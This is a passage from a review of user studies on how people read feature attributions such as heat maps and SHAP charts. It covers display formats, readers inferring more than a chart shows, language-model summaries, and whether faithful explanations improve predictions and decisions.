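If part of the problem is visual, a different display might reduce it, and research on images supports this. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether a heat map matched an object in a photograph. The map appeared as a solid mask, as contour lines or as continuous colour, and the results show that the same scores can lead to different judgements when the display changes. People were also more willing to accept a map that spread beyond the object than one that missed part of it, although the instructions told them to consider both kinds of error. The task concerned the location of the colours, however, and not how important each pixel looked.

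Schuff and colleagues tested two alternatives to ordinary heat maps for text with the 60 participants in the integrated-gradients experiment. One was a bar chart with an upright bar for each word. The bars have the same width, so a long word doesn't get more colour than a short one. They also have a fixed top and bottom, so readers can judge a score without comparing it with the others.

The other alternative kept the colours but adjusted them to cancel the distortions. It uses the statistical model from the main study, which predicts how important a word will seem from its colour $s$ and its other properties $\mathbf{x}$, such as its length. The predicted distortion is

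$$b = u(s', \mathbf{x}) - u(s, \mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}})$$

where $u$ is the predicted importance, $s'$ is the adjusted colour and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}}$ describes a reference word in a reference sentence. If $b$ is positive, the word will seem too important, so the program makes it paler. If $b$ is negative, it makes the word darker. It goes through the sentence many times because changing one word's colour alters the ranks of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it made "thanks" paler and the other parts darker.

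The next table shows which influences were still significant with each display.

| Influence on the rating | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of presentation | No | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | No | Yes | No |
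| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | No | Yes |

The bar chart removed the effect of word length, leaving its fitted curve almost flat. This is also the best evidence that the effect was visual. If people had rated long words higher because they expect long words to matter, they should have done so with bars too. A word's rank still affected its rating, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a fixed top and bottom to stop people from comparing words. Perhaps people compare words because they want to know which ones mattered most, and a clearer scale doesn't change that.

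Colour correction did much worse. Word length still had an effect, although the curve had a different shape, and three influences that weren't significant with ordinary colours became significant. Schuff and colleagues count the order of presentation as a success because its curve was flat with corrected colours, but order had no significant effect with ordinary colours in this experiment either ($p = 0.26$), so there may have been nothing to correct.

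One likely reason is that the correction depends on a statistical model fitted to other people, other sentences and random scores. In the researchers' examples, it removes between 76 and 100 per cent of the distortion that the same model predicts, which doesn't show that it works on readers. Another weakness is the reference word, which is nearly 25 letters long, although the researchers had excluded all words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model. They needed some standard because no rating is correct in itself, and they chose the median of about 10,000 randomly generated contexts, which they describe as arbitrary but neutral. In practice, corrected colours raised ratings by about 0.7 of a point overall, while bars lowered them by about 0.4. Neither change can be called an improvement or a mistake, because there is no correct rating to compare it with.

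Readers may not want the display that distorts least. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts classify 1,000 research articles with help from a model that scored the words in each abstract. The scores appeared as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a horizontal bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighted words' helpfulness at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. They also reported more frustration with bars than with any other display, including plain text. The study had only five participants and didn't measure how accurately they read the scores, so it doesn't contradict the finding about word length. But a doctor who finds bars frustrating may ignore them and so not benefit from their accuracy.

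Some readers also want to know why the highlighted words matter. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants disliked word highlighting because it didn't connect the words to any reasoning. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered. An attribution doesn't contain those reasons, so whoever writes the notes would have to find them elsewhere or make them up. *Saliency Map Verbalization* shows the risk of having a language model write them. When GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, described attributions in sentences, people rated its descriptions far above the other formats. The descriptions included common-sense reasoning and associations but didn't report the scores reliably, so a person could understand every sentence and still be wrong about which words mattered.

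## Whether readers infer more than an attribution contains

A reader can read every score in an attribution correctly and still form a false belief about the model. Suppose a chart gives an applicant's income a score of −9. The chart shows that this income lowered the result, but it doesn't show that a higher income would raise it. The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer, and several experiments have tested whether people notice the limits of that scope.

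### Claims that a chart leaves open

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in Britain to interpret explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease. The models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a decision tree. Both are simple enough to inspect in full, and the researchers took the explanations directly from the models, so they were faithful. About four in five participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

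Every participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease. One was a bar chart of feature importance, which is closely related to a feature attribution and shows how much the model relies on each feature overall. The others were a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual (the smallest change that would reverse the prediction), and the model itself.

Participants saw two claims with each explanation and could mark each claim true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For feature importance, one claim that was impossible to infer was that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars show the size of a feature's influence but not its direction.

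| Explanation | Judged the settled claim correctly | Recognised that the other claim was open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Someone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time, so a figure of 20 per cent suggests that something about the chart or the claim drew people to a definite answer. Skill at reading the explanations didn't help either, since participants who did well on the settled claims recognised about as many open ones as those who did badly.

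Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they were right. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a claim, people who judged it correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. When it did not give enough to judge a claim about feature importance, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Unsure people choosing "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know" can't explain much of this reversal, because the least confident participants chose it 1.95 times in eight questions, against an average of 1.875.

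Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most likely to mislead them. The results in the table fit this conclusion, but each explanation was tested with different claims, and some open claims may be more tempting than others. Many people know that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, so a participant who called the claim about it true may have been right about the model. The mistake was to think that the chart showed it, and the researchers scored only whether people recognised the claim as open. The study therefore measures how often people overread an explanation, not how often they end up with a false belief.

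### A negative score taken as advice

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out how people arrive at such conclusions. The interviews used a small neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 50. An applicant called Alex had scored 31.

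The participants saw three explanations of Alex's score: a chart of Shapley values made with SHAP, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. After each one, the researchers asked which three features had mattered most, whether a particular feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

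All nine people read the ranking and the signs off the SHAP chart correctly. Four of them then treated a feature's sign and size as evidence of which way to change it. One said of the three features with negative scores, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". That may be good advice for the share of payments made on time, but another of the model's features was the percentage of available credit the applicant had already used. If Alex's score for that feature was negative because he was using too much of his credit, increasing the percentage would make things worse.

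Earlier examples in which the sign pointed the wrong way, such as the score of +12, showed that this mistake was possible. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule for reading the scores can reliably avoid it, and people in the interviews made it. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), which compared what people felt they had learned with how they did on a test, reported preliminary results that show the same mistake. Shapley values improved people's understanding but also made them wrongly think they knew how to change a feature to get the outcome they wanted. Only counterfactuals and transparent explanations significantly improved their ability to do this.

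Readers also infer too much from other kinds of explanation. In the interviews, seven of the nine people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine tried to rank features by the slope or shape of the curves. A steep curve shows that changing a feature would move the score a lot, but the feature may have contributed little to the current score if its value is average.

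Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations leaky, a term from programming, where a leaky abstraction hides details that its users turn out to need. A SHAP chart, which hides the comparison with the average applicant, can be leaky for one question and adequate for another. Readers can see which bar is longest without knowing about the comparison, but they need to know about it to realise that the chart doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed.

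Jacovi and colleagues had predicted that readers would fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. The interviews also show that people often fill these gaps with assumptions about how the chart works. However, the interviewers' direct questions may have encouraged people to find an answer by implying that there was one. A larger study needed to give participants an explicit option to say that the chart didn't show the answer.

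### Adding explanations and stating their limits

The researchers next showed the nine participants all three explanations together, which supplied all the missing information they needed to answer the four questions. This did not reliably correct their mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and to use the others as confirmation. One person had ranked the features by the shape of the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart and ignored it.

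A chatbot had a similar weakness. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but didn't tell people why the chart they already had couldn't answer that question. One person read an explanation of feature importance and still believed the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which compares each question with a written description of what the current explanation shows, how it works and what it can't show. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and then presents one that can. This design follows research on correcting misconceptions, which finds that people are more likely to give up a false belief when they learn both why it is wrong and what to believe instead.

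An online study with 316 people tested the two steps separately. Some participants saw SHAP charts and others saw curves. Within each group, a third had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, a third could also use a chatbot that stated the explanation's scope but offered no second explanation, and a third used the full Navigator. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. Participants could answer four of the ten from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

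| What participants had used | SHAP chart, answerable questions | SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With the scope stated | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With the scope stated and a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the SHAP chart alone, people recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions, even though they had a "cannot tell" button. Picking options at random would have given about 28 per cent, so people did no better than chance at noticing what the chart left out.

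Stating the scope helped, and adding a suitable second explanation helped more. The researchers suggest that the second explanation helps because someone who has seen a chart that does show the effect of changing a feature can more easily see that the SHAP chart doesn't. People who had used the full Navigator still gave a definite answer to about a third of the unanswerable questions on the SHAP chart.

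### Whether people only learned to say "cannot tell"

A simpler explanation of these gains is that the chatbots made people more cautious about everything. Participants with chatbots had read an introduction asking them to find out what the attribution could and couldn't show, and then heard repeatedly that the attribution couldn't answer their questions. They might have started choosing "cannot tell" whenever they had any doubt.

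If people who had learned the scope of the SHAP chart had simply changed some of their answers to "cannot tell" at random, they would have done worse on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong. To raise recognition of the unanswerable questions from 28.7 to 49.7 per cent, they would have had to change about 29 per cent of their other answers. Changing the same share of answers to the answerable questions would have cut accuracy there from 67.6 to about 48 per cent. For people who used the full Navigator, the same calculation gives about 33 per cent. Accuracy instead rose to 79.2 and 80.4 per cent respectively, so people had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

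This rules out blanket caution, but participants could still have remembered which questions the chatbot had rejected without understanding why. The test used the same five types of question for both applicants, and for the SHAP chart, three of the five were always unanswerable. The introduction to the chatbot also suggested questions close to those in the test, such as whether improving an applicant's payment rate would increase the score. Asking a new type of question, or testing people again a week later, would show how much they had understood.

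The rise on the answerable questions might also have come from extra practice with the chart, since people with chatbots spent about six or seven minutes using them. No group chatted about the chart for as long without hearing about its limits. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because people used them for similar lengths of time and asked a similar number of questions. Adding a second explanation made almost no difference to the answerable questions but raised recognition of the unanswerable ones by 16 percentage points.

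The paper reports overall accuracies of 49.3, 61.5 and 76.0 per cent for the three SHAP groups, but its separate results for the four answerable and six unanswerable questions imply 44.3, 61.5 and 71.6 per cent. One set of figures must contain a mistake, though the groups rank in the same order in both.

As in the health study, the test measured what people knew about the explanation, so someone with no idea how the model worked could get full marks by choosing "cannot tell". Someone who gave a definite answer might have guessed the model's behaviour correctly from common sense. Knowing that one is guessing is still useful, particularly for a refused applicant who might otherwise spend a year changing the wrong thing.

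### From one case to the whole model

Another unanswerable question in the credit study was whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. Readers can't tell from Alex's SHAP chart, because its scores describe only Alex. In the model $x_1 - x_2^2$, with $x_2$ ranging evenly from 2 to 8 in the background data, $x_2$ scores +12 for someone with $x_2 = 4$ and −36 for someone with $x_2 = 8$. A reader who concluded from the first person's chart that $x_2$ raises the output would be wrong about the second person.

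Readers do infer more from an attribution than it contains. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, who found that users inferred how a whole model behaved from attributions for single cases. Chromik and colleagues connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something in much more detail than they do. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* similarly found that people given Shapley values overestimated how well they could generalise from them.

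Readers can sometimes generalise correctly from explanations, because several well-chosen cases can reveal a pattern that one case can't. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people could predict a model's output after seeing explanations from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. People predicted better when the examples included misclassified and counterfactual cases, especially with LIME. They understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases near the decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the answer. Applicants in such cases also have the most reason to ask what to change.

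### Data scientists and lawyers

Two studies of data scientists, both cited by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, suggest that training doesn't prevent these mistakes. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues found widespread misuse of tools for interpreting models. In 2022 Collaris and colleagues found that data scientists' expectations of attributions for single cases didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. This could easily happen with Shapley values, because the marginal and conditional versions share a name but rest on different assumptions.

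Lawyers have a different reason to care about what an explanation leaves out. European Union data protection law lets people contest certain decisions made entirely by computer, and an explanation may be the only information they have to do so. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a refused loan as if they were advising the bank. The researchers received nine completed questionnaires and conducted six interviews.

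All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour, and most found it unhelpful for understanding the decision. One suspected it was misleading because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the customer's chances. The same reading of importance as advice appeared in the credit interviews, but this expert doubted it. Others complained, correctly, that the chart contained nothing about the individual customer.

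Eight experts also assessed SHAP charts for the individual customer, and their opinions were more mixed. One thought the charts explained the model, two thought they could mislead people, and another called them "too difficult for me". Most considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. But one expert thought that even customers who didn't understand the charts could use them to contest a decision, because they would know where to inquire further.

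These experts seem to have been more alert to missing information than the participants in the credit study. But they specialized in the law on automated decisions, and the questionnaire asked them directly whether each explanation gave enough information. State and colleagues recorded only opinions and self-rated understanding, so an expert who found a chart clear may still have misread it. Several experts wanted plain text instead of a plot, or at least alongside it, and language models can now write such text for any chart.

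### Summaries written by language models

A written summary of an attribution can make people feel that they understand the model, and it can help them answer questions about the model correctly. These two benefits are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence is about the feeling of understanding.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including a SHAP chart and two heat maps, with and without a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Felt understanding rose for all seven explanations, and rose most among people with the least experience of such tools. Results were similar for the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check.

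Participants in the experiment didn't have to answer questions about how a model worked, so the gain could reflect real understanding, false understanding or some of each. The summaries also went beyond describing the charts. The one for a heat map of a faulty circuit board cited an earlier study in which such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, because the researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements of this kind. That gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they don't understand the map. The same summary did clearly state one limit, that the map showed where the model had found an anomaly but not why it occurred.

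A smaller study shows how a summary can add claims to an attribution. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, wrote software that sends SHAP scores to a language model, along with descriptions of the features and the predictive model's purpose. They tested it on predictions of liver disease with five laypeople and two doctors. On a five-point scale, the laypeople rated their understanding at 1.55 with the SHAP charts alone, 2.64 with a generic summary and 3.28 with a summary that used the extra context. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings again measured how well people felt they understood.

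In early trials, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both to its instructions. The definitions address misreading of the chart, but they don't prevent conclusions that go beyond it. One of the improved summaries says that a patient's high level of one enzyme was possibly due to alcohol, although the scores contain no information about drinking. It also takes another enzyme's slightly negative score as a sign that the patient's level might be in a safer range, which the score alone doesn't show. Readers draw this kind of conclusion by themselves, and a patient can't tell which statements come from the scores and which from the language model's general knowledge. GPT-3.5's descriptions of heat maps, which people also rated highly, had a similar fault.

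There is some evidence that summaries also improve tested understanding. In an experiment by Martens and colleagues, described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language models turned SHAP scores into short narratives. On an objective measure, people who read the narratives tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores. General users also found the narratives more convincing in 93 per cent of cases. That is an advantage only if the narrative adds nothing the scores don't support, which can't be established by a test that covers only what is in the scores. In the health study, people who read the stated information well were no better at recognising what was missing.

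Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, are more pessimistic. They generated summaries of SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use and tested whether the summaries helped with five tasks, including predicting how the forecast would respond to a change in a feature. The summaries did not improve accuracy on any task. In the first, estimating the size of the forecast's error, accuracy was 41.7 per cent with the SHAP scores and performance figures, and 39.2 per cent with a summary added. They also report that summaries raised confidence, and that this effect came from the presence of text rather than its content.

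However, the readers in this experiment were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the summaries. A language model can read a table of numbers as easily as a paragraph, so it gains little from a summary meant for people who would struggle with the table. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about human readers. Even in the first task, adding a summary to the scores raised confidence only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

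The strongest evidence that generated text can reduce overreading comes from the credit study, where GPT-5.1 wrote the Navigator's replies. The model did not have to work out the limits of each explanation, because the researchers had written them down in advance. Ordinary software computed the scores. Even so, the system chose a suitable way to answer only 83 of the 100 questions checked.

That study also collected ratings of the explanations, and these did not follow the test results. People who had learned the scope of the SHAP chart recognised far more unanswerable questions than people who saw the chart alone, but they rated the explanation as significantly less detailed. The two groups' ratings of how easy it was to understand did not differ significantly. A developer who chose the version that users rated as more detailed would have picked the one they understood less well.

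## Whether more faithful attributions help people decide better

A refused borrower wants to know what to change, and a doctor wants to know when to overrule the software. If a faithful attribution helps neither of them, it is hard to see how its faithfulness is useful. This is the main reason to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute, since participants in the credit study gave lower marks for detail to the version that taught them more.

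In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and their colleagues turn this idea into a test. People call a linear model interpretable because they can work out what it will return for an input they haven't seen. An explanation should therefore count as useful if people who have studied it predict the model better than people who haven't:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy at predicting the model after studying explanations}}{\text{accuracy at predicting the model without them}}$$

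People will predict a model's behavior poorly if the explanation they are given is false, even if it is clear, or if it is true but they can't follow it. Prediction accuracy therefore reflects both faithfulness and comprehensibility in a single number, and measuring it doesn't require deleting words or pixels.

Colin and colleagues' test also avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring user performance. Their invented system highlighted punctuation whenever the model was wrong, so people did better without learning anything about the model. This works only while people can see the highlights. Colin and colleagues show explanations during training but remove them for the test, in which people predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. A heat map that merely gives away the answer for one image therefore doesn't help people with a new one.

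### Predicting the model

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying the images, some saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods and some saw none. A control group saw heat maps of whatever was eye-catching in the picture, computed without the classifier.

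One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Another distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, in cases where the leaf's outline did not help. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the utility of each kind of heat map, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heat map.

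| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last round of the husky task, people who had studied GradCAM's heat maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen none. The control group did no better than people without heat maps, so the gain came from information about the classifier. No method helped people predict the classifier's answers on the foxes.

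The researchers then compared utility with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores. The researchers warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may make methods less useful. But they tested six methods, and only two tasks had any method that helped, so the comparison has about a dozen informative points. Deletion scores also depend on how a classifier reacts to damaged pictures. The result is a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score, but it is weak evidence that a more accurate account of the classifier would be less useful.

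Colin and colleagues suspect that the heat maps failed on the foxes because of the format itself. A heat map can mark an ear without showing whether the classifier responded to its shape, width or colour, just as the score for "Mexican" in the restaurant review didn't show what the word represented. Heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, and the foxes' highlighted parts looked very alike for every method. The heat maps' deletion scores were no worse on the foxes, and the maps were no more complicated, judging by how far the image files could be compressed.

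This explanation fits the data, but with only three tasks, other differences between them could have produced the same pattern. For example, the ImageNet classifier may not have followed any rule simple enough for anyone to learn from 15 pictures.

### Judging whether the model is right

Predicting a model's behavior is useful to a developer, who can retrain a classifier that relies on snow, but a doctor usually has to decide whether one particular answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen gave 320 lay people this kind of decision in their 2021 paper, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was correct.

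Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had named. One type of heat map came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had subtly altered the rest to make the classifier fail.

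| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (another attribution method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three heat maps. People did about as well with the map of the most prominent object, which contained no information about the classifier, as with the other two. On unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, accuracy was 84.8 per cent with confidence alone and reached 88.8 per cent with a heat map. But the map of the most prominent object also brought people well above the classifier's own 80.8 per cent. Heat maps may have helped by directing attention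 to the object, which doesn't require them to be faithful.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that automatic scores for heat maps correlated only weakly with how well people did (0.22 at most). These scores measured overlap with boxes that people had drawn around the objects, so the finding is evidence against using plausibility to predict usefulness, but it doesn't test faithfulness. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar images got 76.7 per cent of decisions right and the five who saw GradCAM got 68.0 per cent right, although all five knew attribution methods well.

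Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose a classifier is right with probability $A$. Someone who accepts every label is also right with probability $A$. Rejecting a wrong label is a gain and rejecting a correct one is a loss, so people beat this strategy only if

$$\frac{\text{share of wrong labels rejected}}{\text{share of correct labels rejected}} > \frac{A}{1 - A}$$

The classifier in this experiment was right on 73.3 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so people would need to reject wrong labels at more than 2.7 times the rate for correct ones. If the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio would need to be more than 9. An attribution can help only if the reasons for a label look worse when the label is wrong and people know enough to notice. For example, someone who can't tell a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog won't learn much from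 a highlighted ear, even if the highlight is faithful.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

The 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues examines the question using the kind of data that banks use instead of photographs. Five of its seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, and the other two are at the University of Porto. Feedzai would presumably prefer to find that explanations help its customers, which makes the mostly negative results somewhat more credible.

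The audit covered eight versions of the Shapley value and five tasks: card fraud, maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Its 37 participants made 3,735 case reviews. The paper often calls them analysts, but only five were professional fraud analysts. About two thirds of the participants already knew what Shapley values were.

Reviewers saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. For comparison, some reviews came without an explanation. All the explanations used the same display, so they differed only in the attribution scores and the comments derived from them.

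The researchers report most results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If people are right 75 per cent of the time, their odds of being right are 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. The table compares confidence and accuracy with those for no explanation, and clarity with that of the average explanation. A lower deletion score is better.

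| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's mean | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values from the feature's whole range | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from a random case (marginal) | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values from a different random case for each feature | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
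| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The version that replaces absent features with zero had the best deletion score, but people found it the least clear. Its lead on deletion was small compared with the variation in the scores, so it may not have been the most faithful. The deletion test would also have favoured this version if it deleted features by setting them to zero.

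Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that automatic scores don't indicate how useful an explanation is. In individual reviews, they found that better results on deletion scores and other measures were not associated with reviewers finding the explanation clearer or feeling more confident. Charts that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence. But nobody tested what the reviewers had understood. The audit also can't show whether faithfulness predicts better decisions, because no version measurably affected accuracy.

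The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from about 67 to 81 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm.

To produce charts quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. They describe the estimates as highly accurate, but some versions were much less accurate than others. The estimate named the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 90 per cent of the time for the zero baseline, 63 per cent for the conditional version, and 53 per cent for the version with values that would change the prediction. The last two versions raised confidence most, but their charts most often put the wrong feature first, even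 by that version's own definition.

The paper interprets higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Its results are a reason to worry about this but don't establish it, because people who had been too cautious could become more confident without making worse decisions. To show automation bias, the researchers would need to find that people followed the model's wrong suggestions more often when they had an explanation.

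### What doctors and students trusted

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) told people how faithful an explanation was. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various invented image classifiers. Each classifier came with a highlighted picture and a faithfulness score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The highlight covered either the part of the picture that an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. They told everyone that all the classifiers were 97 per cent accurate.

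Answers ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average answer changed for chest X-rays, a task that the doctors understood and the students did not.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant highlight instead of irrelevant, high faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant highlight instead of irrelevant, low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0 |
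| High faithfulness instead of low, relevant highlight | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High faithfulness instead of low, irrelevant highlight | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with what they know, and that lay people base theirs on faithfulness. The first conclusion has good support. People whom the researchers taught to tell two kinds of butterfly apart behaved like the doctors. The evidence for the second is much weaker, since only one of the four comparisons of high and low faithfulness among lay people was significant, and the lay people in it were doctors judging butterflies they had learned nothing about.

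The paper calls the experts' behaviour a bias, which is only partly fair. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the lung, a doctor has good reason to reject it. The mistake is in the second row, where the explanation has a faithfulness score of 0.05 and so reveals almost nothing about the classifier. The position of its highlight shouldn't matter, but it still moved the doctors' answers by 1.11 points, about three fifths as much as when the explanation was faithful. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than any "F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score (the paper's "F-score").

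A warning that an attribution may be unfaithful might therefore have less effect on the people with the most relevant knowledge. Few attributions come with such a warning, and anyone who wanted to add one would have to choose among tests of faithfulness that often disagree.

### Experiments in which attributions helped

Attributions have a better record outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which attributions helped people predict a book's category from its text, judge the sentiment of film reviews, spot fake reviews, and predict from medical data which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. Feng and Boyd-Graber found that highlighted words helped people answer questions better. Dinu and colleagues found an exception in house prices, where attributions were of marginal use and sometimes did harm.

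A gain in accuracy doesn't show that people understood the attribution. In one of these studies, Bansal and colleagues traced the improvement to people accepting the model's answers more often, whether or not the answers were correct. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and people alone are right 70 per cent. If a chart persuades people to follow the model in 80 per cent of cases instead of half, whether or not the model is right, their accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent. An equally persuasive but meaningless chart would raise their accuracy just as much, and would lower it if the model were less accurate than the people using it.

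The husky experiment is stronger evidence because people had to predict the classifier without any heat map in view, and the uninformative heat maps didn't help them. In the experiment by González and colleagues, highlighting also helped people predict an odd model that they otherwise couldn't work out, although they could still see the highlighting when they answered. In both cases the model followed a simple rule, and people mostly needed to know where to look. Faithful attributions therefore seem able to teach people such rules. It is much less certain whether they help with decisions about single cases, where the model's errors may follow no visible pattern.

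### Naming the object or understanding the model

Developers of new methods now often report that their attributions are both more faithful and easier to understand. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) computes Shapley values for shapes in an image, such as "large elongated structure", instead of for pixels or square patches. On ImageNet it scored 0.126 on deletion and 0.876 on insertion, compared with 0.253 and 0.685 for GradCAM.

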